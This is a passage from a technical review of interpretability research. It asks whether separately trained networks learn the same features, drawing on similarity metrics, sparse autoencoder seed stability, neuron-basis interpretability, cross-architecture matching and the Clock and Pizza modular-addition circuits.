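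It is unclear whether the similarity between vision and language models is still growing. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that it continues in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. They also found that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models that receive the same kind of input are.

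Language models show a similar difference between coarse and fine agreement. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared the distances between sentences in 16 models. The average correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Part of this difference may come from the method, since correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of distances.

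The Aristotelian hypothesis says that as networks become more capable, they increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout. Wu and Khosla measured how much agreement of each kind there is, not whether it increases with capability, so their result only appears to contradict the hypothesis. Either kind of agreement can also be high when the other is low. In one of their simulations, 20 points form five groups. Moving the groups around while keeping each one intact gives a perfect local score and a global score of 0.14. Shuffling the points within each group instead gives a local score of −0.16 and a global score of 0.93.

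The choice of inputs also matters. Wu and Khosla found a correlation of 0.48 across varied sentences, but only 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form and different words. Giving both networks the same inputs is therefore not completely neutral, because any choice of inputs brings out some distinctions and not others.

### Structure and distance

Gröger and colleagues compared metrics that differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and does not depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences by finding a global metric that also does not depend on exact distances.

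Another score is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with capability after calibration. It closely tracked the nearest-neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then required distances to match as well. They divided each network's distances by a typical large distance in that network, to put them on the same scale, and gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

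$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $t=1$, 0.39 when $t=0.1$, and almost zero when $t=0.01$. Over the same range, the average nearest-neighbour score fell from 86% of its original value to 39% and then 6%. The spanning-tree score fell almost identically.

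The stricter test was bound to lower the weights somewhat. The weaker link with capability, which appeared for both metrics, is more informative. More capable models are more alike in which inputs they group together, but this trend is much less clear for how far apart they place them. You et al. conclude that the important distinction is between structure and distance, not between local and global.

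The evidence for global structure is weaker than it appears, however. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, as long as no two distances are equal. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the spanning-tree score is mostly another measure of local agreement. The trees usually shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size.

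### Does the choice of metric make the answer arbitrary?

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because many of the metrics can be ranked by strictness. If the distances in two networks all match except for an overall change of scale, the networks must also have a CKA of 1, the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but the reverse is not true. Shi and colleagues therefore propose describing what two networks share by listing the tests they pass. A complete and consistent answer could then be that two networks have the same neighbours at different distances.

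This is a better position than the one Thomasson described for categories, where any property would do, because networks can fail these tests and the pattern of failures can point to a cause. In a simplified mathematical model, Shi and colleagues show that two networks with different training objectives can end up with all their distances in the same order but with different sizes. If vision and language models differed only in this way, one consistent rule for stretching and shrinking distances would account for the mismatch. Such a rule explained almost no more of the mismatch than a simple change of scale and offset did, so those models differ in more than the sizes of their distances.

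A low score on a strict metric can also reflect a detail of the training method rather than a difference in standpoint. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs, using the same task and source of data but different random starting weights. Without weight decay, none of 500 pairs reached a CKA of 0.99, even in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached that score once they had about 4,000 examples. In Ziyin and Chuang's linear model, by contrast, weight decay broke the match.

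Some choices remain arbitrary because they change the answer without reflecting a question anyone wanted to ask. Huh and colleagues cut off the most extreme activations before comparing networks. With this step, Shi and colleagues found that larger BLOOMZ language models were more similar to vision models, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and nearest-neighbour score at a middle layer. Without it, the correlation was −0.92. Even the metric that had survived calibration could therefore show the opposite trend. Until researchers have a good reason to choose how to treat extreme activations, claims that similarity grows with size will be less secure than claims about large differences in how much networks share.

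Choosing a metric mostly makes the question more exact, and strong universality has to be tested with strict metrics. Text encoders with similar training come fairly close to passing, since they differ by little more than a rotation. Vision and language models don't come close, although they agree on broad groupings far more often than they would by chance. Neither finding requires a neutral metric, because anyone who runs the same test can check the result, whatever categories they prefer.

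## Whether a single network has one correct list of features

Similarity metrics compare whole activation spaces without identifying individual features. But the universality hypothesis is about features, so testing it directly requires a list of them for each network. If a single network's activity can be divided up in many equally good ways, Thomasson's point about endless divisions already applies to that network. A researcher could then say whether two particular lists match, but not whether the two networks have the same features.

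Researchers can investigate whether a network has one correct list of features by training different sparse autoencoders on the same trained network. If such a list exists and the autoencoders can find it, every run should produce the same directions, apart from their order.

### Two autoencoders on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two autoencoders learned noticeably different directions when only their random starting weights differed. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Each autoencoder had about 33,000 directions.

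Each dictionary entry has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which detects the feature, as well as its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one so that the paired vectors were as similar as possible on average. They did this once using the rows and once using the columns, and counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries with 131,000 directions shared only 30%.

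The similarities fell into two distinct clusters, one high and one low, so most of the other entries fell well short of a match. Comparing more runs reduced the number of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched entries were still easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the entry it was paired with responded to characters inside longer words.

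Paulo and Belrose explain that the quantity an autoencoder minimizes has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and that different starting weights lead to different minima. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features a network actually uses. This is a reasonable view of dictionaries, but it leaves open whether a correct list exists, because an unreliable search can end in different places even when there is only one right answer.

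### The length of the list

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To study the effect of dictionary size, they compared eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions.

They added directions from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some directions raised the error because the smaller dictionary already had their information, so the reconstruction now included it twice. Others lowered the error because they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had a direction for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768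 entries had nothing close to it.

The duplicates point to a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A small autoencoder might learn those six, and would need two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, and would need only one. If the blue part and the square part each have size 1, and every direction in the dictionary has length 1, the coefficients add up to

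$$1+1=2\quad\text{with six directions,}\qquad \sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41\quad\text{with nine.}$$

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the longer one incurs a smaller penalty on its coefficients. The training objective therefore favours the longer list, which obscures how the network works. Anyone can translate between the two schemes, as with the two ontologies' ways of representing mothers, but the network has a feature for blue under only one of them.

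To see whether real dictionaries contain combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The new autoencoder broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

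However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the large dictionary's directions, so they left out much of what made each direction distinctive. And a direction that overlaps with those for science and fame could still work as a single unit in the network's computation. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task, which is similar to Sowa's advice to ontologists.

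### Stable directions and unstable ones

Pairwise comparisons show how many directions two runs share, but not which ones would keep coming back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data and different starting weights. Each had 16,384 directions and could use 64 at a time. For each direction $e_i$ in one dictionary, they estimated the probability that it would reappear in another:

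$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\left\{\max_j\,\cos\big(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge0.7\right\}.$$

This is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain at least one direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to $e_i$.

The average was about 0.75, but directions varied widely. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which came from a different model, a stricter test and dictionaries eight times as long. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer dictionaries overlap less.

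The stable directions carried most of the information that GPT-2 needed. Unstable directions were active on 0.18% of words and word pieces, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable directions for every stable one. Removing the stable directions still did far more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model.

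The stable and unstable directions also responded to different things. In automatically written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable directions and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable directions and 32% of stable ones. The runs therefore shared much of what mattered for prediction, and where they differed, the differences more often involved spelling and punctuation.

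Even the unstable directions had some structure. As a group, they effectively occupied about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. They also occupied much the same dimensions in every run. Some overlap is inevitable, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures on average 60% of a random direction's squared length. But the most important dimensions from one run also gave a good approximation to the unstable directions in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often produced different directions within the same region of activation space.

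### Three directions in a plane

Two dictionaries can describe the same thing even if none of their directions match. Suppose one autoencoder learns three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three in the same plane, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

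Yet both sets span the same plane, and either can rebuild any point in it with at most two positive coefficients. Here are the coefficients for three points at distance 1 from the centre:

| Angle of the point | First set | Sum | Second set | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 at 0° | 1 | 1 at 60°, 1 at 300° | 2 |
| 30° | 1.15 at 0°, 0.58 at 120° | 1.73 | 1.15 at 60°, 0.58 at 300° | 1.73 |
| 60° | 1 at 0°, 1 at 120° | 2 | 1 at 60° | 1 |

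If the data are spread evenly around a circle, the coefficients add up to about 1.65 on average for both sets. The training objective therefore has the same value for both sets and for the infinitely many rotated versions. The plane is a real part of the network's representation, but there is no correct choice of three directions within it.

If the data cluster at 0, 120 and 240 degrees instead, the first set needs a total of 1 for each point and the second needs 2. The first set is then the correct list, and the second autoencoder has missed it. The mismatch between the sets looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to examine how the data are distributed in the plane to tell them apart.

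Gerasimov and colleagues ran a simulation in which a correct list of features existed, but the autoencoders did not find all of it. They generated data from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing from one run to another, although the runs partly recovered the plane itself. They say the result shows how instability can arise but does not show that all the unstable directions in GPT-2 arise this way.

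In other cases, a single direction may be the wrong unit to count as a feature. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of directions in GPT-2 represented the days of the week as points on a circle. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the feature could be the circle, with the directions serving only to specify positions on it.

Choosing one dictionary does not always remove the ambiguity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a version of a well-known result: some dictionaries can fit the data well without determining which of their directions are active. Suppose a dictionary contains four directions: right, up, up-right and down-right. A point two units right and one unit up is 2 of "right" plus 1 of "up", but it is also 2.12 of "up-right" plus 0.71 of "down-right", and both descriptions use two directions. The result shows that such dictionaries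 exist, but not that the dictionaries of real networks are like this.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

The amount of instability also depends on the kind of autoencoder. The kind described earlier penalizes the coefficients. A newer kind, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several such numbers, and JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each direction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of the same length:

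| Kind of autoencoder | Directions active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on coefficients | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The older kind had almost no unstable directions, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. So the 10% for TopK depends on the method as well as on GPT-2. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

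Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, made another small change by adding a slight penalty on the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of features that passed a strict test of matching across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. These shares count only directions still in use, and the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary. In one comparison, the number of directions in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699.

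Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size. But it seems to have done more than discard bad entries, since 35% of 1,699 is about 600 features, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330.

Gerasimov and colleagues also collected the most reproducible directions from many runs into a new dictionary of the usual size. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary dictionary. A list that many runs largely agree on can therefore be fairly complete. But the further training made some of the directions less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

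An autoencoder might also produce reproducible directions whatever it is given. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity related to social emotions.

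Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable directions fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the directions could still score well. The stable directions in the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend a good deal on what the model had learned.

These comparisons between autoencoder seeds neither confirm nor refute universality, because they vary the autoencoder and keep the network fixed. Two dictionaries for one network can share only 30% of their entries, so dictionaries for two networks with exactly the same features could match just as poorly. A poor match between networks is evidence that their features differ only if it is clearly worse than the match between autoencoders trained on the same network.

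Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, varied both the network seed and the autoencoder seed for networks that solve physics equations. Across autoencoder seeds on the same network, only 1% to 2% of directions matched with a cosine above 0.7. They also removed the directions that best tracked physical quantities, such as the height of a moving wave, and measured how much the solution changed. For four of the six equations, the effect was about equally concentrated across network seeds. This is a much weaker result than finding the same features in each network, but comparing the dictionaries entry by entry would not have revealed it.

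### Neurons as the network's own division

Sparse autoencoders can place their directions anywhere in activation space, but a network's neurons may already provide a preferred set. In a language model's MLP blocks, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own number. Rotating the activations before this step and rotating them back afterward can change what the network computes. Suppose the function turns negative numbers into zeros. Without the rotation, the activations $(1,-1)$ become $(1,0)$. With a 45-degree rotation, they first become $(1.41,0)$, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$.

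Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, by contrast, allow any reversible transformation of a hidden layer. The nonlinear function rules out most of these, so the neurons are a division of the MLP's activity that no researcher chose. (This does not apply to the activations that Leask and Gerasimov's teams studied, which came from the residual stream, a running total to which each block adds its output.)

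A preferred way of dividing a network into units is little help in comparing features if nobody can understand the units. For years, many neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be understood. The case for neurons revived in January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the directions from autoencoders.

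In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that most neurons are understandable on their own. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

Cammarata also rejects some of the evidence that had turned researchers away from neurons. Cammarata now thinks the team misread the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature spreads over dog neurons, because no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

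*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the inputs have little in common. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

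Descriptions of neurons can also be accurate enough to test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a language model short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, the language model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activated a neuron. The researchers also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the network they tested raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept, however, that some neurons have several meanings.

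Many neurons can still remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each word or word piece fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A full account of a large model's computation would therefore be very long, but these counts do not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is about what individual neurons mean.

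That estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that letter pair. Each step makes sense, but few people would put all three under one heading. So even if the network determines the units, people still have to decide how to describe them, and their choice could make the same neuron look like one feature or several.

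Readable neurons would not rule out other good ways to divide a network into features either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that features could be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the neurons. In practice, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

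Neurons come close to meeting two of Leask and colleagues' three requirements. They are unique apart from their order and scale, and together they account for everything an MLP adds to the residual stream. But they are not always atomic. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network at different sizes, and a smaller one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. The level of detail then depends on the network's size rather than on a researcher's choice of dictionary. Even if each network has one correct list, lists from networks of different sizes would not match one to one, and a fair comparison would have to let one neuron correspond to several.

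## Whether separately trained networks learn matching features

Researchers don't choose a network's neurons, so finding the same neurons in two networks would be direct evidence that training leads to the same features. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found some matches between GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. They called a neuron universal if its activations were strongly correlated with those of a neuron in another model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues followed such neurons through training.

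### Neurons across seeds

Nandan and colleagues recorded the activations of every neuron in five GPT-2 Small models on 5 million words and word pieces. For each neuron $k$ in one model, they looked for the neuron in another model with the highest correlation, $\rho$. Among tens of thousands of neurons, some will correlate with $k$ by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying the second model's activations by a random matrix, which turns each neuron into a random mixture of the originals, and subtracted the result:

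$$\text{excess}_k=\max_{\ell}\rho_{k\ell}-\max_{\ell}\rho^{\text{scrambled}}_{k\ell}.$$

A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, a best correlation of 0.8 would pass, but 0.6 would not.

Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons met the threshold for a match. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 cut it to 2.4%. The models differed only in random seed, so different standpoints cannot explain why about 94% of neurons had no match at the original threshold.

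The strictness of the test may explain part of it. Suppose one model has a single neuron for the names of months and another has a separate neuron for each of the twelve months. If the months are equally common, the general neuron's correlation with each specific one is about $\sqrt{1/12}\approx0.29$. None of these neurons would count as universal, although both models represent months. Nandan and colleagues acknowledge that they compared single neurons and not families of neurons.

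The universal neurons seem to be important. More than 80% of those at one stage of training were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to the other 94% of neurons changed them very little. That second result is surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment. But it agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found for autoencoder directions, where the ones that recurred carried most of the information GPT-2 needed.

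### Features across architectures

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two language models of different design. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, which uses earlier words directly. Mamba-130M keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at each word. Both models learned from the same text and split words into pieces in the same way.

Mamba has no real counterpart to a Transformer's MLP neurons, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models. They ran a million words and word pieces through the models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activations had the highest correlation with it. They also compared Pythia's features with three alternatives:

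| Pythia's features compared with those from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random autoencoders with as many features, active as often | below 0.20 |

Wang and colleagues also compared autoencoders on a single network, so their results show how much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. With the same network, the average score is 0.19 below perfect. Changing the network's seed lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.04 more. On this measure, unstable autoencoders account for more of the mismatch than differences between the networks do.

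The effect of architecture is probably a little larger than 0.04. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many possible partners in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. The method also lets several features share one partner, which makes it more lenient than the one-to-one matching that Paulo and Belrose used.

Individual features varied widely around these averages. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba, and more than 60% matched Mamba about as well as they matched the other Pythia model. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. For instance, a feature for the phrase "more or less" appeared in layer 6 of 12 in Pythia and layer 12 of 24 in Mamba.

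Neurons were much harder to match across the two architectures than the autoencoders' directions. Pythia's neurons had an average correlation of 0.29 with their best matches in Mamba, compared with 0.08 by chance. Each network may divide its activity among neurons in its own way.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), a more recent comparison of the same two families, classes 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with features of a small Pythia model, but this result depends heavily on how the paper defines a match. It scores each pair of features by dividing the number of inputs that activate both by the number that activate at least one, and counts anything above 0.35 as aligned. The highest score for any feature was 0.41. Two detectors for the same phrase should score close to 1, and two unrelated features that were each active half the time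 would score 0.33 by chance. The percentage means little unless we know what unrelated features in these models would score.

### Groups of features

Two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space with different directions, so networks might share groups of features even where single features don't match. Lan, Torr and colleagues tested this on pairs of language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most, then checked whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. If the features for "January" and "February" are close together in one model, for example, their partners should be close together in the other.

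For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was 0.70 on a version of canonical correlation analysis. When the researchers paired the same features at random, it fell to 0.009. They also looked at groups of features that respond to related words:

| Group | Two Pythia models | Random pairing | Two Gemma models | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
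| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Only the result for countries in the Gemma models could easily be chance ($p=0.07$), and that group had just 21 features.

These scores describe a minority of the features in each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair. This usually left about 20%. Random pairing is a fair baseline for the remaining features, but they were already the most likely to match.

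The result also depends on the metric. Canonical correlation ignores stretching, so Lan and colleagues used a second measure that compares the distances between features. For the same two Gemma layers, it gave 0.195, far above the chance level of 0.0004 but much lower than the 0.70 from canonical correlation. Comparisons of whole activation spaces also show good agreement on lenient tests and less on strict ones.

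Features may still be a better unit of comparison than raw activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that networks usually agree more about which inputs are neighbours when researchers compare autoencoder features instead of raw activations. This improvement was especially common between networks that take different kinds of input. Some of the mismatch between vision and language models may therefore come from the part of the activations that autoencoders discard.

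### Rotating one network onto another

If two networks hold the same features in rotated spaces, a single rotation should align them all. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia-70m models that differed in seed. On most layers, an autoencoder from one model did worse on another model than always guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a rotation using a single batch of text, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

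This reconstruction result is only weak evidence of universality. In a much smaller model, McCann replaced the activations with random noise that had the same average and the same correlations between neurons, and the autoencoder still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct points well when their distribution has roughly the right shape, even if they contain none of its features.

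Comparing features one at a time is more informative. McCann applied one autoencoder to both models and checked whether each feature was active on the same words in both. Depending on the layer, between 0% and 8% of features had a correlation above 0.5 before the rotation, and between 15% and 51% did afterwards. The rotation improves the match for many features, but about half remain poorly matched even in the best layer.

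McCann also found that separately trained dictionaries matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Such close matches are hard to reconcile with the claim that the spaces differ by a random rotation. Among 4,096 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the closest one to a given direction would typically have a cosine below 0.2. Possibly the autoencoders started from the same random directions, which changed little during training. The matches would then be evidence about the autoencoders, not the models.

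Other studies have found rotations between less similar models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), for example, found them between models that learned different human languages. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) looked for a single space into which five models could each be rotated, but this worked well only at the final layer. In the middle layers, the shared rotations scored 0.26 to 0.40, while less restricted linear maps between pairs of models scored 0.56 to 0.67. Lan and colleagues had found the best matches in middle layers, but they compared selected features, whereas the later study compared whole activations.

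### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can train one dictionary on several networks at once, instead of training separate autoencoders and matching them afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three vision models with different training goals. DinoV2 learned from images alone, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and the third learned to label photographs.

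At each step, the method picks one network $i$ at random and converts its activations into a list of coefficients $Z^{(i)}$. It then uses those coefficients to rebuild the activations $A^{(j)}$ of all three networks, each with its own set of directions $D^{(j)}$. Training minimizes the total error:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F.$$

A dictionary entry is useful to the extent that it can be inferred from any of the networks and helps reconstruct the activations of the others. Thasarathan and colleagues found shared entries for curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. Entries shared by more of the networks tended to be more important for reconstructing their activations. They also found evidence that DinoV2 had features the other two networks lacked, as one would expect if training goals affect which features a network learns.

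The method builds sharing into the training, so shared entries are expected. If a network's activations contain enough information to detect a crowd, its encoder can learn to detect one even if the network never uses "crowd" as a feature. Joint training also produced shared entries that were absent from separate autoencoders. These could be real features that are hard to find in one network, or they could exist only because the method rewards sharing.

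*SharedSAE* (2026) imposes agreement even more directly on language models by making them all use the same active entries for each stretch of text. A better test is to add a network after the dictionary is finished. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on four language models, each with an adapter that translates its activations into a common space. A fifth model, OLMo, later received its own adapter, while the dictionary stayed the same. The dictionary left 10.6% of the variation in OLMo's translated activations unexplained, compared with 13% to 15% for the original four. However, this variation is measured in the common space, so the figure excludes anything peculiar to OLMo that the adapter left out.

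### Circuits and algorithms

Networks could also share features but use them differently, or do the same things with different features. Wang and colleagues studied a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada" was followed by "Lovelace" earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. In a good example of weak universality, Pythia and Mamba have similarly structured circuits for this, but Mamba often writes the information about a word into its state one position late.

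Algorithms are easier to compare in small networks that learn a single mathematical task. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks of several designs to combine the elements of a group. For example, there are six ways to turn or flip an equilateral triangle so that it fits its own outline, and they form a group because doing one and then another always has the same result as one of the six. Mathematicians can represent each element as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. A group usually has several such representations.

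The networks consistently learned an algorithm based on these representations. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family of possible features and circuits, but which ones a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality. One could also draw a clear but more precise conclusion from it, that the task determines which features and circuits are possible and a network learns some of them by chance.

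### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition seemed to be a worse case for universality. It is addition that wraps around, so that on a 12-hour clock 8 plus 8 is 4. Networks that learn it place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/n$, where $n$ is the number of hours and the frequency $f$ is a whole number. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two circuits that start from these points. The "Clock" adds the angles, and the "Pizza" adds the points themselves:

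$$\text{Clock: }\big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\big(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\big).$$

Here are four sums that all equal 4 on a 12-hour clock, with $f=1$:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 120°, distance 1 from the centre | 60°, distance 2 |
| 1 + 3 | 120°, distance 1 | 60°, distance 1.73 |
| 0 + 4 | 120°, distance 1 | 60°, distance 1 |
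| 5 + 11 | 120°, distance 1 | at the centre |

The Clock sends every pair with the same sum to the same point, but it has to multiply coordinates to do so, while the Pizza only has to add them. In the Pizza, numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, and the network needs other frequencies to recover the answer. Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks with ordinary attention could learn the Clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza.

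Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, found that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They grouped all the neurons in a layer that had the same frequency and studied each group as a whole. Earlier work had shown that the input to each neuron in the first layer after attention is approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),$$

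where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are shifts that vary from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's activity lies in a plane and forms the Pizza's disc. If they vary independently, it needs four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with coordinates

$$(\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a,\ \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_b).$$

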